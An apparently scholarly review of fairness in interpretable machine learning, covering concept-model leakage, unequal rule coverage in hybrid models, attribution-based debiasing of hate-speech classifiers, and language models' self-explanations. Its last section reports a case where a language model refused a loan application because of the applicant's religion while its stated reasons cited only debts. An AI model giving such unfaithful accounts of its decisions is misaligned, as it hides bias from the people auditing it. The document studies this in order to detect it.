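Many researchers treat leakage as a defect to eliminate. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), for example, describes it as reducing both interpretability and people's ability to correct a model through its concepts. In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga challenged this view in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will often be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

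- **Sufficiency:** the model retains everything in the image that helps predict the answer and that the concepts leave out.
- **Localisation:** the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that changes when a person corrects that concept.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga trains the model to predict well after replacing all its concept scores with the true values. On the bird data, with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. The two models also relied on similar concepts. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species, about as many as two non-leaking models that differed only in their random seed.

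This is good evidence that leakage can make a model more accurate without changing how it uses its main concepts, but much weaker evidence that leakage is safe for protected groups. The extra 26 points of accuracy came from information outside the named concepts, and comparing the top five weights cannot show what that information was. It is probably harmless in bird photographs, but it could include gender in photographs of people.

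The sufficiency condition can even require a model to retain gender. Suppose that among photographs with the same concepts, 70% of the photographs of women are labeled "cooking", 70% of the photographs of men are labeled "frying", and nothing else in the images helps predict the label. With equal numbers of men and women, the concepts alone give 50% accuracy, and adding gender raises this to 70%. A model that meets the condition must therefore keep gender in its unnamed units. It could label every woman "cooking" and every man "frying" while giving identical explanations for both, and its leakage would still count as benign.

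Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help models learn shortcuts that violate fairness, but sets the concern aside because all neural networks can learn shortcuts. That is true, but a concept-based model, unlike an ordinary network, comes with a list of concepts that appears to rule shortcuts out.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proved that correcting a concept can increase a model's error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. The predictor may have learned to combine a mistaken score with the unnamed information, so correcting only the score produces a combination it hasn't learned to handle.

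They then tested leaky models on the bird data by correcting 50 concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, the models usually performed better once every concept was correct. But in 91.2% of the sequences, the model at some point performed worse than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for each correction that increases the error reduced that share to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy.

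These results matter for protected groups because a person can sometimes repair a biased prediction by correcting its concepts. If a model often overlooks stoves in photographs of men, a reviewer who adds the missing stove might make the prediction worse. But the study used no sensitive attributes, and its measure of harm is an average over all images. If a correction reduced the error by 0.02 for 90% of people and raised it by 0.10 for the other 10%, the average would fall by 0.008 and the correction would count as safe, even if the 10% were all from one group.

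Neither paper tested whether eliminating leakage would reduce accuracy more for one group than another. A more direct check would be to replace the answer with gender in Makonnen and colleagues' formula, and measure how much the scores and unnamed units reveal about gender beyond what the true concepts reveal. Someone would have to label the true concepts in each image, and automatically generated lists like Tong and colleagues' are designed to avoid that labeling.

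## Hybrid models: which groups receive an interpretable decision

Selector-predictor networks and concept models give everyone the same kind of explanation, but hybrid models do not. A hybrid model uses short, readable rules to decide the cases they cover and a black box to decide the rest. A loan applicant whose case matches a rule can see exactly why she was refused, while another may learn only that no rule applied to her. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, found that the chance of getting a rule-based decision can differ greatly by age, sex and race. This problem is separate from the unequal explanation quality described earlier.

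### How training chooses the covered cases

Jabbar Zare and colleagues give an example that predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data. The model uses the first line that fits the defendant.

1. No prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend.
2. More than five prior crimes and aged 24 to 30: will reoffend.
3. One to three prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend.
4. Anyone else: use the prediction of a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees.

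The list also shows which defendants it defers to the forest, including everyone under 24, who therefore cannot get an interpretable prediction. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026), which extends hybrid models from rules and linear formulas to decision trees, points out that the decision to defer a case is always interpretable.

Here the rules use age directly, but coverage can differ between groups even if the rules never mention the protected attribute. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, start with a trained black box and search for the rules that minimise

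error rate + a × (number of conditions in the rules) − c × (share of people the rules cover)

where a is the price of each condition and c the reward for coverage. Adding a rule with m conditions that covers a further share s of people improves this total only if

rule's error rate − black box's error rate < c − a × m / s

with both error rates measured on the people the new rule covers. Suppose a is 0.005, c is 0.1 and the rule has two conditions. If it covers 20% of applicants, training accepts it even when its error rate is almost 5 points higher than the black box's. If it covers 5%, its error rate must be more than 10 points lower. A pattern common among men, such as long unbroken employment, can therefore earn a rule when an equally reliable pattern found mainly among a smaller number of women cannot.

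Groups can also differ in how easy their cases are. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) describes an alternative that trains the rules first, on the easiest cases, and then trains the black box with extra weight on the others. If the recorded inputs predict repayment less well for women, fewer of their cases will be easy.

In one of Wang and Lin's models, two rules covered 71.6% of people in the census income data. One covers people aged 41 or under who work less than 40 hours a week, have no capital gains and are not married to a civilian spouse. Neither rule mentions sex, but working hours and marital status often differ between men and women, so the rules can cover a different share of each group. Both rules predict an income below $50,000. If a lender approved only people with a higher predicted income, every interpretable decision would be a refusal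 and every approval would come from the black box.

That model was 85.0% accurate, compared with 85.6% for the black box alone. On two other datasets, about coupons and police searches, accuracy fell steadily as the rules covered more people.

### Measuring unequal and arbitrary coverage

Jabbar Zare and colleagues define a group's interpretability coverage, IC, as the share of its members whom the rules decide. Interpretability Coverage Disparity is the difference between the best-covered and worst-covered groups:

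ICD = largest group IC − smallest group IC.

It has the same form as the demographic parity gap, with "decided by a rule" in place of "approved".

Their second measure concerns individuals. Several hybrid models may be about equally accurate but cover different people. Let ICF(x) be the share of these models whose rules cover person x. Interpretability Coverage Arbitrariness is

ICA(x) = 1 − 2 × |ICF(x) − ½|.

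If 900 of 1,000 models cover someone, ICA is 0.2, and two models picked at random disagree about that person 18% of the time. If 500 cover them, ICA is 1 and the two models disagree half the time.

The researchers used COMPAS (7,214 defendants), the census income data and an employment survey (208,358 people). They compared age, sex and racial groups under four methods that combine rules with a random forest. Hybrid Rule Set and Companion Rule List search for rules partly at random. HybridCORELSPost, which trains the forest before the rules, and HybridCORELSPre, which trains it after them, search systematically. For each method, the researchers trained 10,010 models on resampled data and sorted them into four ranges of overall coverage. They kept the models whose training accuracy was within about 1% of a reference model's in the same range.

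Coverage differed substantially between groups in nearly every setting. In several cases ICD approached 1, meaning that the rules made decisions for almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. On COMPAS, Hybrid Rule Set generally covered African-American defendants less often than the other racial groups. ICD usually peaked when the rules covered a moderate share of people. This pattern was statistically significant in 29 of the 36 combinations of method, dataset and attribute, and in 34 when the researchers allowed a 5% difference in accuracy.

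Arbitrariness was also highest at middling coverage, under all four methods. The researchers plot its distribution and give no single rate of disagreement.

Both patterns are partly arithmetic. If the rules cover 10% of people and two groups are equally large, ICD cannot exceed 20 points. Average ICA cannot exceed 0.2, because a person's ICA is twice the smaller of ICF and 1 − ICF. At 50% coverage, both can reach their maximum.

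Some of the measured arbitrariness may also come from grouping models with different coverage. Suppose half the models in a range cover the same 26% of people, and the other half cover those people plus another 23%. Everyone in that additional 23% has an ICA of 1, but only because the models differ in how many people they cover. A lender that chose a coverage level first would face less uncertainty about who gets an interpretable decision.

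Some methods make it difficult to choose a coverage level. When Ferry and colleagues reran Companion Rule List on COMPAS with different random seeds, a user who wanted at least 50% coverage would have had to accept about 75% in half of the runs. Their HybridCORELS methods let the user set a minimum, but an overall minimum does not guarantee that each group reaches it. If there are equal numbers of men and women, 65% coverage could mean that 80% of men and 50% of women receive an interpretable decision.

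### A lender with equal approval rates

Suppose a lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and its two rules apply only to people with five unbroken years of employment. One rule approves those with no missed payments, and the other refuses those with any. Eighty of the men and 50 of the women have five unbroken years of employment, so a black box decides the applications of the other 20 men and 50 women.

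| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by a rule | 40 | 35 |
| Refused by a rule | 40 | 15 |
| Approved by the black box | 10 | 15 |
| Refused by the black box | 10 | 35 |
| Total approved | 50 | 50 |

The demographic parity gap is zero, but ICD is 30 points. The difference rises to 50 points among refused applicants, who have the most reason to want an explanation. A rule explains the decision for 40 of the 50 refused men (80%) but only 15 of the 50 refused women (30%).

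ICD does not measure this, because it is calculated without outcomes. If the rules had instead approved 10 women and refused 40, and the black box had approved 40 and refused 10, ICD would still be 30 points and the approval rates would still be equal. But 80% of refused women would have a readable reason, the same share as for men.

The readable part can also misrepresent the whole model. In the table, the rules approve 70% of the women they cover and 50% of the men, while the black box approves 30% of the women it decides and 50% of the men. An auditor who examined only the rules would conclude that the lender favours women, and would miss the black box's much lower approval rate for women.

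### Equalising coverage

Jabbar Zare and colleagues added a limit on ICD to the two HybridCORELS methods. Whenever the search finds a better set of rules, it compares coverage across groups and discards the set if the difference is too large. The search needs group labels for the training data, but the finished rules don't have to use them.

With a limit of 5 points, ICD fell substantially on people outside the training data and varied less between models. Accuracy hardly changed, and the models needed at most slightly more rules. On COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute, average accuracy was stable even with a limit of 1 point. The limit had no clear effect on arbitrariness, because models can cover equal shares of men and women but cover different individuals.

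Gaps in outcomes often shrank as well, though not in every setting. Among the HybridCORELSPost models with the highest coverage on COMPAS, tightening the limit from 25 to 5 points reduced the average demographic parity gap between the sexes from about 22 to 16 points and the equal opportunity gap from about 25 to 18.

A limit on ICD does not require anyone's coverage to rise. The lender could meet it by adding a condition that sends 30 more men to the black box, which would leave 50% of each sex with readable decisions without helping any women. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises this kind of "levelling down", in which a method achieves parity by making some people worse off. A minimum coverage for each group would prevent it.

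Equal coverage also doesn't guarantee useful rules. The HybridCORELS search starts from a single rule that gives everyone the most common prediction. This rule covers 100% of every group, so its ICD is zero, but it provides no information about how applicants differ.

Another option is to use interpretable models for everyone. *FairMOE* (Germino, Moniz and Chawla, 2024) combines three black boxes with four types of model it treats as interpretable. For each person, the system finds the models whose predictions change least when the protected attributes change. It then picks the one most likely to be right, with a cap on how often it can use a black box. Without a cap, it used black boxes for 37.2% of predictions on average. Allowing black boxes improved accuracy by less than 1% on eight of nine datasets, compared with using none.

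This suggests that a lender could often eliminate coverage disparity with little downside. However, some of the interpretable models were much harder to read than a two-condition rule. They included logistic regressions on data with up to 443 inputs and a method that compares each person with up to 45 similar cases.

### Whether unequal coverage is unfair

This is arguably unfair because knowing the rule helps a person challenge a decision. A man refused for missed payments can check the lender's records, correct a mistake, or argue that one missed payment is a poor reason to refuse a loan. A woman refused by the black box may get a post-hoc explanation, and the law may still require the lender to give her specific reasons, but the explanation may not reflect how the model decided. If women are refused this way more often than men, they have less chance to challenge mistakes, even though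 the lender approves both at the same rate.

It is still uncertain how much people gain from a readable decision. Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave it to future user studies to determine whether greater coverage improves understanding. A rule-based refusal may also be easy to understand but impossible to act on, for example if it depends on a career break ten years ago. A woman whose case is deferred to the black box can at least learn that her employment record was the reason for the deferral, which may be useful evidence that the rules disadvantage women.

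The opposing argument is that a group may have low coverage because no short rule works well for it. Suppose the lender extends its rules to 30 of the women with career breaks. If the black box correctly decides 90% of their cases and the best short rule 80%, the change causes three more mistakes. Accuracy falls by 3 points for women but by only 1.5 points overall.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, give a theoretical reason to expect such harms. They study simple rules that pool applicants who differ in relevant ways and give everyone in a pool its average score. For example, a college that stops reading admissions essays treats strong and weak writers alike, so disadvantaged students with excellent essays lose a way to stand out. They assume that the disadvantaged group has fewer highly qualified applicants, but that equally qualified people deserve the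 same score whatever their group. Under these assumptions, they prove that for any such simple rule, some more complex rule selects both better applicants and more people from the disadvantaged group.

The theorem shows that a better method exists, but a particular black box may not be one. For example, a random forest trained on biased lending records could treat women worse than a simple rule would. The theorem also leaves out the benefit of being able to contest a decision.

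Restricting rules to cases that look easy doesn't make them equally reliable for everyone. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied classifiers that answer only when confident. On a language task, answering only the most confident half of cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group, but from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the classifier became more selective. People whose cases a simple rule decides could therefore be at a disadvantage.

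Deferral can protect people if the case goes to a careful human reviewer. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, use readable checks to withhold predictions that appear unfair so that a person can review them. This reduced group differences in errors and favourable decisions among the remaining predictions. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) lets the user set the rate of deferral for each group, which could keep one group from waiting for review much more often than another.

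Jabbar Zare and colleagues found a small loss of accuracy, which weakens the claim that equal coverage usually requires bad rules. But they report accuracy for all groups combined, which could hide a larger loss for the group whose coverage rose. The narrower equal opportunity gap doesn't rule this out, because levelling down can also narrow a gap. Reporting each group's accuracy before and after the limit, with separate figures for people who moved from the black box to a rule, would show whether women received more wrong decisions in exchange for interpretable ones.

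## Hate-speech classifiers: using explanations to find and reduce bias

Researchers have also used explanations to find unfairness in a model and train it away, with much of this work focusing on hate-speech classifiers. These classifiers often flag harmless posts just because the posts mention a group. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained the language model BERT on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The trained model flagged a *New York Times* sentence about "black against black" ethnic hatred in Africa. Words such as "muslim" and "black" were among the best predictors of hate in the Gab posts, so a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of hate.

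Commercial services have had the same fault. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five of them in 2024 and found that they often relied on words that name groups (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). On one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic.

Some newer systems miss more hate speech about certain groups, rather than raising more false alarms about them. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (September 2026) gave four language models 421 sentences, each in seven versions that differed only in the group they named. False alarms differed little between groups, but two models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

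### What an attribution on a group word can show

Suppose a classifier gives "My neighbour is gay" a 70% probability of being toxic. An attribution method called occlusion hides one word at a time and records how the prediction changes. If hiding "gay" lowers the probability to 10%, the word's attribution is 60 percentage points. Replacing "gay" with "straight" might lower the probability from 70% to 15%, which would confirm that the classifier treats the two groups differently. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) uses similar test sentences, such as "I am" followed by the name of a group, on the principle that the group named should hardly affect the prediction.

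A large attribution on a group's name can be appropriate. "I can't stand Muslims" is hateful and "I can't stand Mondays" is not, so a good classifier has to use the word "Muslims" to tell them apart. The attribution shows that the word affected the prediction, but a person still has to judge whether it should have done so.

Kennedy and colleagues therefore measured how much a word matters whatever surrounds it. Their method replaces the neighbouring words with alternatives drawn from a language model, and calculates

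φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)]

where s(x) is the classifier's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate". A high φ for "muslim" means that the word raises the score even in varied contexts. On the Gab posts, "muslim", "jews" and "mexican" were among the 20 words with the highest averages, in a list that otherwise included many slurs.

### A test of three uses

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether attributions can be used to spot biased predictions, pick the fairest of several models, and reduce bias during training. They used online comments that mention a race (Black or white), a gender or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish), excluding those that use slurs against these groups. They trained two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and prompted three larger language models, Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to judge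 whether a comment was toxic. They also made fairer versions of each, for example by balancing the training data or telling the language models not to rely on stereotypes.

They measured fairness between groups by comparing accuracy, the share of harmless comments flagged (the false-positive rate) and the share of toxic comments missed (the false-negative rate). For each of these,

group gap = Σ |rate for group g − average rate across groups|.

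With two groups, this is simply the difference between them. A further measure concerns single comments:

individual unfairness = |p(x) − average p(x with another group's words)|

where p is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. If the model is 80% sure that a comment about Black people is toxic, but only 70% sure after "white" replaces "black", individual unfairness is 10 points.

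On race, both models had a larger gap in false negatives (toxic comments they missed) than in false positives. The ordinary BERT classifier had a false-negative gap of 10.0 points and a false-positive gap of 0.5, while Qwen3-4B had gaps of 13.3 and 7.1 points.

### Spotting biased predictions

The researchers tried 16 variants of 11 attribution methods. For each comment, they took the largest attribution, positive or negative, on any group word and called this the model's reliance on group words. They then correlated reliance with individual unfairness, separately for each group and predicted label, and averaged the sizes of the correlations. The table gives results for race.

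| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, overall size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

A language model represents each word by hundreds of numbers, and the gradient has a value for each. The two gradient rows differ in how they combine these values. One uses the average, in which positive and negative values cancel, and the other avoids this by using the overall size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values.

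Even a correlation of 0.32 can be useful for deciding which predictions to check. In the half of Qwen3-4B's predictions with the highest gradient reliance, individual unfairness averaged 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 in the other half. Prompting Qwen3-4B to report whether bias had influenced its answers worked much worse. It flagged only 86 of 4,000 predictions, and these were less unfair than the rest.

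The model's confidence may explain part of this success. When a model is almost certain, small changes to a comment barely change the predicted probability, so both the gradient and individual unfairness tend to be small. Comparing the results with a ranking based on confidence alone would show how much the attributions add.

Occlusion's success is also unsurprising, because it closely resembles the measure of unfairness. Both alter the group word and record how the output changes, but occlusion hides the word while individual unfairness replaces it. An auditor with a list of group words could make the replacement directly, with about the same amount of computation when there are only two groups. Attributions are more useful when a complete list is hard to write. In one test, the researchers computed attributions only for pronouns such as "he" and "her", but measured unfairness with 222 words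 for each gender. Detection was almost as good as when they computed attributions for the full list.

Standard faithfulness tests did not identify the explanation methods that were best at detecting bias. On BERT, DecompX had the best scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which test whether the highest-rated words drive the prediction, but its correlation with individual unfairness was 0.40. Attention weights scored much worse on both tests but had a correlation of 0.62. Faithfulness tests cover every word in a comment, whereas detecting this kind of bias depends only on the words that refer to a group.

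People could also use some of the attributions to judge bias. In a small study with 48 comments, annotators looked at attributions and rated how far each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with individual unfairness when the occlusion scores didn't show whether each word counted for or against the prediction, and 0.34 when they did. With the method that annotators found easiest to interpret, the correlation was only 0.12.

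### Choosing the fairest model

A platform with several candidate classifiers might choose the one that relies least on group words. Wang and colleagues tested this approach with seven versions of each trained classifier and four versions of each prompted model. They ranked the versions by average reliance on group words in 200 to 500 validation comments, then compared that ranking with a ranking by individual unfairness on separate test comments.

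No attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of measuring individual unfairness on the validation comments. For the prompted models, that approach ranked all four versions correctly. Attributions were also often slower to compute, so the researchers advise against using them to select models.

A method can spot biased predictions within each model and still fail to compare models, as in this invented example.

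| | Reliance in three comments | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 2, 4, 6 points |
| Model B | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 1, 2, 3 points |

Within each model, predictions that rely more on group words tend to be more unfair, so the attributions identify the model's most biased predictions. But model B is fairer even though it relies more on group words on average. Attributions have no common scale across models, and Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias change the attributions as well as the predictions.

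For the gaps between groups in accuracy and error rates, neither the attributions nor the gaps measured on validation comments predicted the ranking on test comments better than chance. A platform that cares about equal error rates would therefore need more data for either approach.

### Penalising attributions during training

Instead of only inspecting attributions, developers can train a classifier to keep them low on group words. Kennedy and colleagues minimised

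prediction error + α × Σ φ(w)²

where the sum covers the group words in a post and α sets the strength of the penalty. They compared this with deleting 25 group words from every post. The table shows how well each classifier found hate in Gab posts, and how many of 12,500 news articles containing group words it correctly left alone. The researchers assumed that none of the articles was hateful.

| Training | F1 on Gab posts | Hateful posts found | News articles left alone |
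|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 66.8% | 77.8% |
| Group words deleted | 63.4 | 60.1% | 89.8% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0% | 83.2% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 69.4% | 90.1% |

Deleting the group words reduced false alarms but also made the classifier miss more hate speech. The stronger penalty reduced false alarms just as much without making the classifier miss more hate speech, probably because φ averages over different contexts, so the classifier could still learn that a group word matters in combination with particular other words.

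The benefit was less reliable when other researchers repeated the experiment. In *Reproducibility Report*, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) found that the weaker penalty raised the share of news articles not flagged as hate speech from 70.5% to 74.6%. For classifiers trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the original study had reported that the stronger penalty raised this share from 92.3% to 95.4%, but Purohit and colleagues found that the share fell slightly, from 91.9% to 90.9%.

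Neither study compared groups. A classifier that wrongly flags 10% of articles overall might wrongly flag 15% of those about Muslims and 5% of those about white people. Wang and colleagues did compare groups, and they tested penalties based on several attribution methods. They tried five strengths of each penalty and, for each fairness measure, chose the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness on validation data.

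The penalties consistently narrowed the false-negative gap for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy. Other effects varied, with individual unfairness falling for race and the accuracy gap falling for gender. The results below are for race, using BERT and a penalty based on Integrated Gradients, averaged over three runs.

| Measure, in percentage points | Ordinary BERT | With penalty |
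|---|---|---|
| False-negative gap | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| False-positive gap | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Accuracy gap | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.6 | 3.0 |

The penalty greatly reduced the gap in missed toxic comments but increased the gap in false positives. The paper prints identical figures for the false-positive and accuracy gaps, so one of them may be a copying error. However, another version of the penalty had a similar false-positive gap, 3.7 points.

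The penalised classifiers had an advantage because they were chosen from five penalty strengths, while the ordinary classifier had only one version. This probably explains little of the improvement in the false-negative gap, since group gaps on validation comments hardly predicted gaps on test comments. The consistent improvement across models and two datasets is better evidence that the penalty itself helped.

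### Low attributions with unequal errors

A classifier can achieve the low attributions that a penalty rewards without treating groups equally. Suppose it ignores group words and flags every comment that contains "crime". If that word appears in 30 of 100 harmless comments about Black people and 10 of 100 about white people, the false-positive gap is 20 points because "crime" acts as a proxy for race. Yet individual unfairness and the attributions on group words are both zero.

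Wang and colleagues' results include a real case of this kind. One of their comparison methods, counterfactual data augmentation, trains the classifier on extra copies of comments with the group words exchanged. Like penalising attributions, it is meant to stop group words from affecting the classifier's predictions. For BERT and race, it reduced individual unfairness from 3.2 to 0.5 points, so exchanging the words hardly mattered any more. But the classifier's errors became more unequal, with the false-negative gap growing from 10.0 to 18.5 points and the false-positive gap from 0.5 to 5.9.

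In an earlier study, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) found that lower attribution to a protected feature had no consistent effect on group fairness across four tabular datasets. Wang and colleagues think their results were better because they chose the penalty's strength based on fairness, whereas the earlier study chose it based on accuracy. If they are right, the fairness check is an essential part of the remedy.

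A low attribution doesn't guarantee that a classifier ignores the group word. A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to the numbers that represent a word, but replacing "black" with "white" is a large change. The gradient can be zero at both words while the classifier gives the two comments different scores.

Penalising an attribution method's scores during training can also make that method less useful for detecting bias. Wang and colleagues repeated the detection test on classifiers they had trained with these penalties. Attention weights became much worse at detecting bias, especially when the penalty had targeted attention. Occlusion and most methods based on the overall size of gradients still worked well. An auditor should therefore not rely on the attribution method that the developer penalised in training.

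Lowering attributions could also worsen the failure that Wang and Song found. A classifier that gives too little weight to "women" may treat "I can't stand women like you" as a personal quarrel. Kennedy and colleagues found that their penalty did not reduce the share of hateful posts the classifier detected, but they did not report that share for each group.

### HateXplain and the words people mark

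Developers can instead train a classifier to use the words that people consider important, an approach known as rationale supervision. Much of this research uses HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts that annotators labelled as normal, offensive or hateful. The annotators also recorded which groups the posts targeted and, for 11,071 posts, marked the words that justified the label.

Rationale supervision can work against an attribution penalty. The penalty discourages a classifier from using group words, but annotators sometimes mark those words as reasons for their labels. In a post that compared refugees to rabid foxes, for example, they marked "refugees" as well as "rabid" and "foxes".

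Closer agreement with annotators does not reliably make a classifier better at judging posts about identity groups. Eilertsen and colleagues found mixed results for their classifier on such posts, and also compared it with two other versions of BERT that learned from annotators' words. All the explanations below are attention weights, and AUROC measures how well each model separates toxic from normal posts that mention identity groups.

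| Version of BERT | Overlap with annotators' words (0 to 1) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.130 | 0.762 |
| HateXplain's original rationale supervision | 0.120 | 0.807 |
| BERT-MRP, which first learns to predict hidden annotations | 0.141 | 0.815 |
| Eilertsen and colleagues' version | 0.539 | 0.714 |

Training on the annotators' words probably does not explain why the version that agreed with them most had the lowest AUROC. When Eilertsen and colleagues increased the weight of that training from 0 to 100, the overlap rose from 0.019 to 0.572, but the AUROC stayed between 0.711 and 0.722, including at weight 0, when the model had learned nothing from those words.

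### Rationale supervision with an adversary

In October 2026, Talukdar and colleagues combined the two kinds of training mentioned earlier, on marked words and against an adversary, in a method called Fair-REF. They scored each explanation from 0 to 1 by how highly it ranked the marked words, averaged the scores for each of eight targeted groups, and defined

explanation fairness gap = highest group average − lowest group average.

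Fair-REF trains RoBERTa to minimise

classification error + 0.2 × error on marked words − 0.5 × adversary's error.

The minus sign rewards RoBERTa when the adversary fails to identify the targeted group. The researchers then used Integrated Gradients and SHAP to explain the trained classifier.

With Integrated Gradients, the explanation fairness gap was 0.08 for BERT, 0.06 for ordinary RoBERTa and 0.03 for Fair-REF. With SHAP, it was 0.07, 0.05 and 0.02. BERT's 0.08 appears to be wrong, because its group averages range from 0.47 for posts about refugees to 0.58 for posts about women, a gap of 0.11. In the detailed results, Fair-REF raised the average for every group, from 0.56 to 0.60 for refugees and from 0.61 to 0.63 for women. But a summary table gives 0.60 for women, which would be a slight fall.

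The next table compares Fair-REF with the simpler versions.

| Version of RoBERTa | Agreement with annotators | Gap, Integrated Gradients | Gap, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.55 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| With marked words | 0.58 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| With adversary | 0.56 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| With both (Fair-REF) | 0.59 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

The marked words accounted for most of the improvement in agreement, and the adversary accounted for most of the reduction in the gap. Increasing the adversary's weight from 0 to 1 narrowed the Integrated Gradients gap from 0.061 to 0.024, while classification F1 fell from 75.4 to 73.3. All results come from a single random seed, which is another reason not to rely on small differences.

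Talukdar and colleagues conclude that fair predictions and fair explanations are related but distinct goals. This is plausible, but they base it on the finding that RoBERTa classified posts better than BERT and still had a sizeable explanation gap. That comparison relates explanations to overall accuracy, not to fairness. The study's classification scores combine all groups, so they don't show whether Fair-REF made errors more equal across groups.

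The explanation gap also provides little information about harmless posts that mention a group. Talukdar and colleagues could calculate it only for posts with marked words, and annotators marked words mainly in offensive and hateful posts. A classifier could therefore have no explanation gap and still flag harmless posts about Muslims far more often than harmless posts about white people.

Even for hateful posts, agreement with annotators measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, as Talukdar and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a classifier flags the post about refugees and foxes only because it contains "refugees". A faithful explanation would highlight that word alone, and a moderator might realise that the classifier would flag harmless posts about refugees too. An explanation that also highlighted "rabid" and "foxes" would agree better with the annotators but would hide the flaw.

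## Language models that explain their own decisions

A language model can explain its decisions in ordinary sentences. A lender might show one a loan application and ask whether to approve it and why. The explanation is jointly trained, because the same network produces the decision and the reason. The network first learns to continue text that people wrote, and its developers then adjust it using ratings of its responses. Raters can judge whether a reason is clear and sensible, but they cannot see which parts of the application led to the decision, so this training rewards plausibility more directly than faithfulness. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), people find these explanations convincing, but it is unclear whether they describe the model's behaviour accurately.

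A selector-predictor network at least restricts what its predictor receives, but a language model reads the whole application, including the applicant's name, regardless of what its stated reason mentions.

### Reasoning before the answer and justification after it

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe this as two steps. Given an application x, the model M produces reasoning c and then an answer y:

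c ~ M(· | x), then y ~ M(· | x, c).

The answer depends on c, so the reasoning can change the decision. With a justification e that comes afterwards, the order is

y ~ M(· | x), then e ~ M(· | x, y).

Here e cannot affect the decision, as with other post-hoc explanations.

Reasoning written before the answer can still be unfaithful, because x is an input to both steps. The applicant's name can affect the answer directly or affect how the reasoning presents the other facts. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4. Two loan applications were the same except for a sentence about religious affiliation. The model refused one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither answer cited religion. If the reasoning determined the answers, this was a form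 of leakage, because religion affected the decision through the reasoning without appearing in it.

### Changing only the applicant's sex

A simple test can reveal such omissions.

1. Make two versions of each case that differ only in the person's name, sex or race.
2. Ask the model for a decision and a reason in both versions.
3. Where the decisions differ, check whether either reason cites the attribute.

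This test uses the paired loan applications described earlier but also checks the reasons. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 loan applications twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's.

| | Approved as a man's | Refused as a man's |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as a woman's | 450 | 50 |
| Refused as a woman's | 20 | 480 |

The model approves 50% of the women's versions and 47% of the men's, a demographic parity gap of 3 points. Differences in income or debt can't explain the gap, because both versions contain the same figures. To rule out chance, McNemar's test looks only at the 70 applications whose outcome changed:

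(|50 − 20| − 1)² / (50 + 20) = 12.0.

If sex had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time, so the evidence of an effect is strong. Suppose the model's reasons mention sex in 7 of the 70 cases, or 10%. Arcuschin and colleagues treat an influence as unstated if the rate is 30% or lower, so sex would count as an unstated influence here. The reasons would mostly mention income and debt, which would hide the gap from anyone reading them.

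The third step can mislead if the model sometimes gives different answers to the same application. Suppose random variation caused the 20 changes in men's favour and another 20 in women's favour. Sex then caused only 30 of the 70 changes, so reasons that cited it in all 30 would reach a rate of 43%. If a model with more random variation had 115 changes in women's favour and 85 in men's, the gap would still be 3 points, but reasons that cited sex for all 30 changes it caused would reach only 15%. The model would fail the test despite disclosing sex every time it mattered. Asking for each decision many times would help separate the effect of sex from random variation.

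### Early tests with stereotypes

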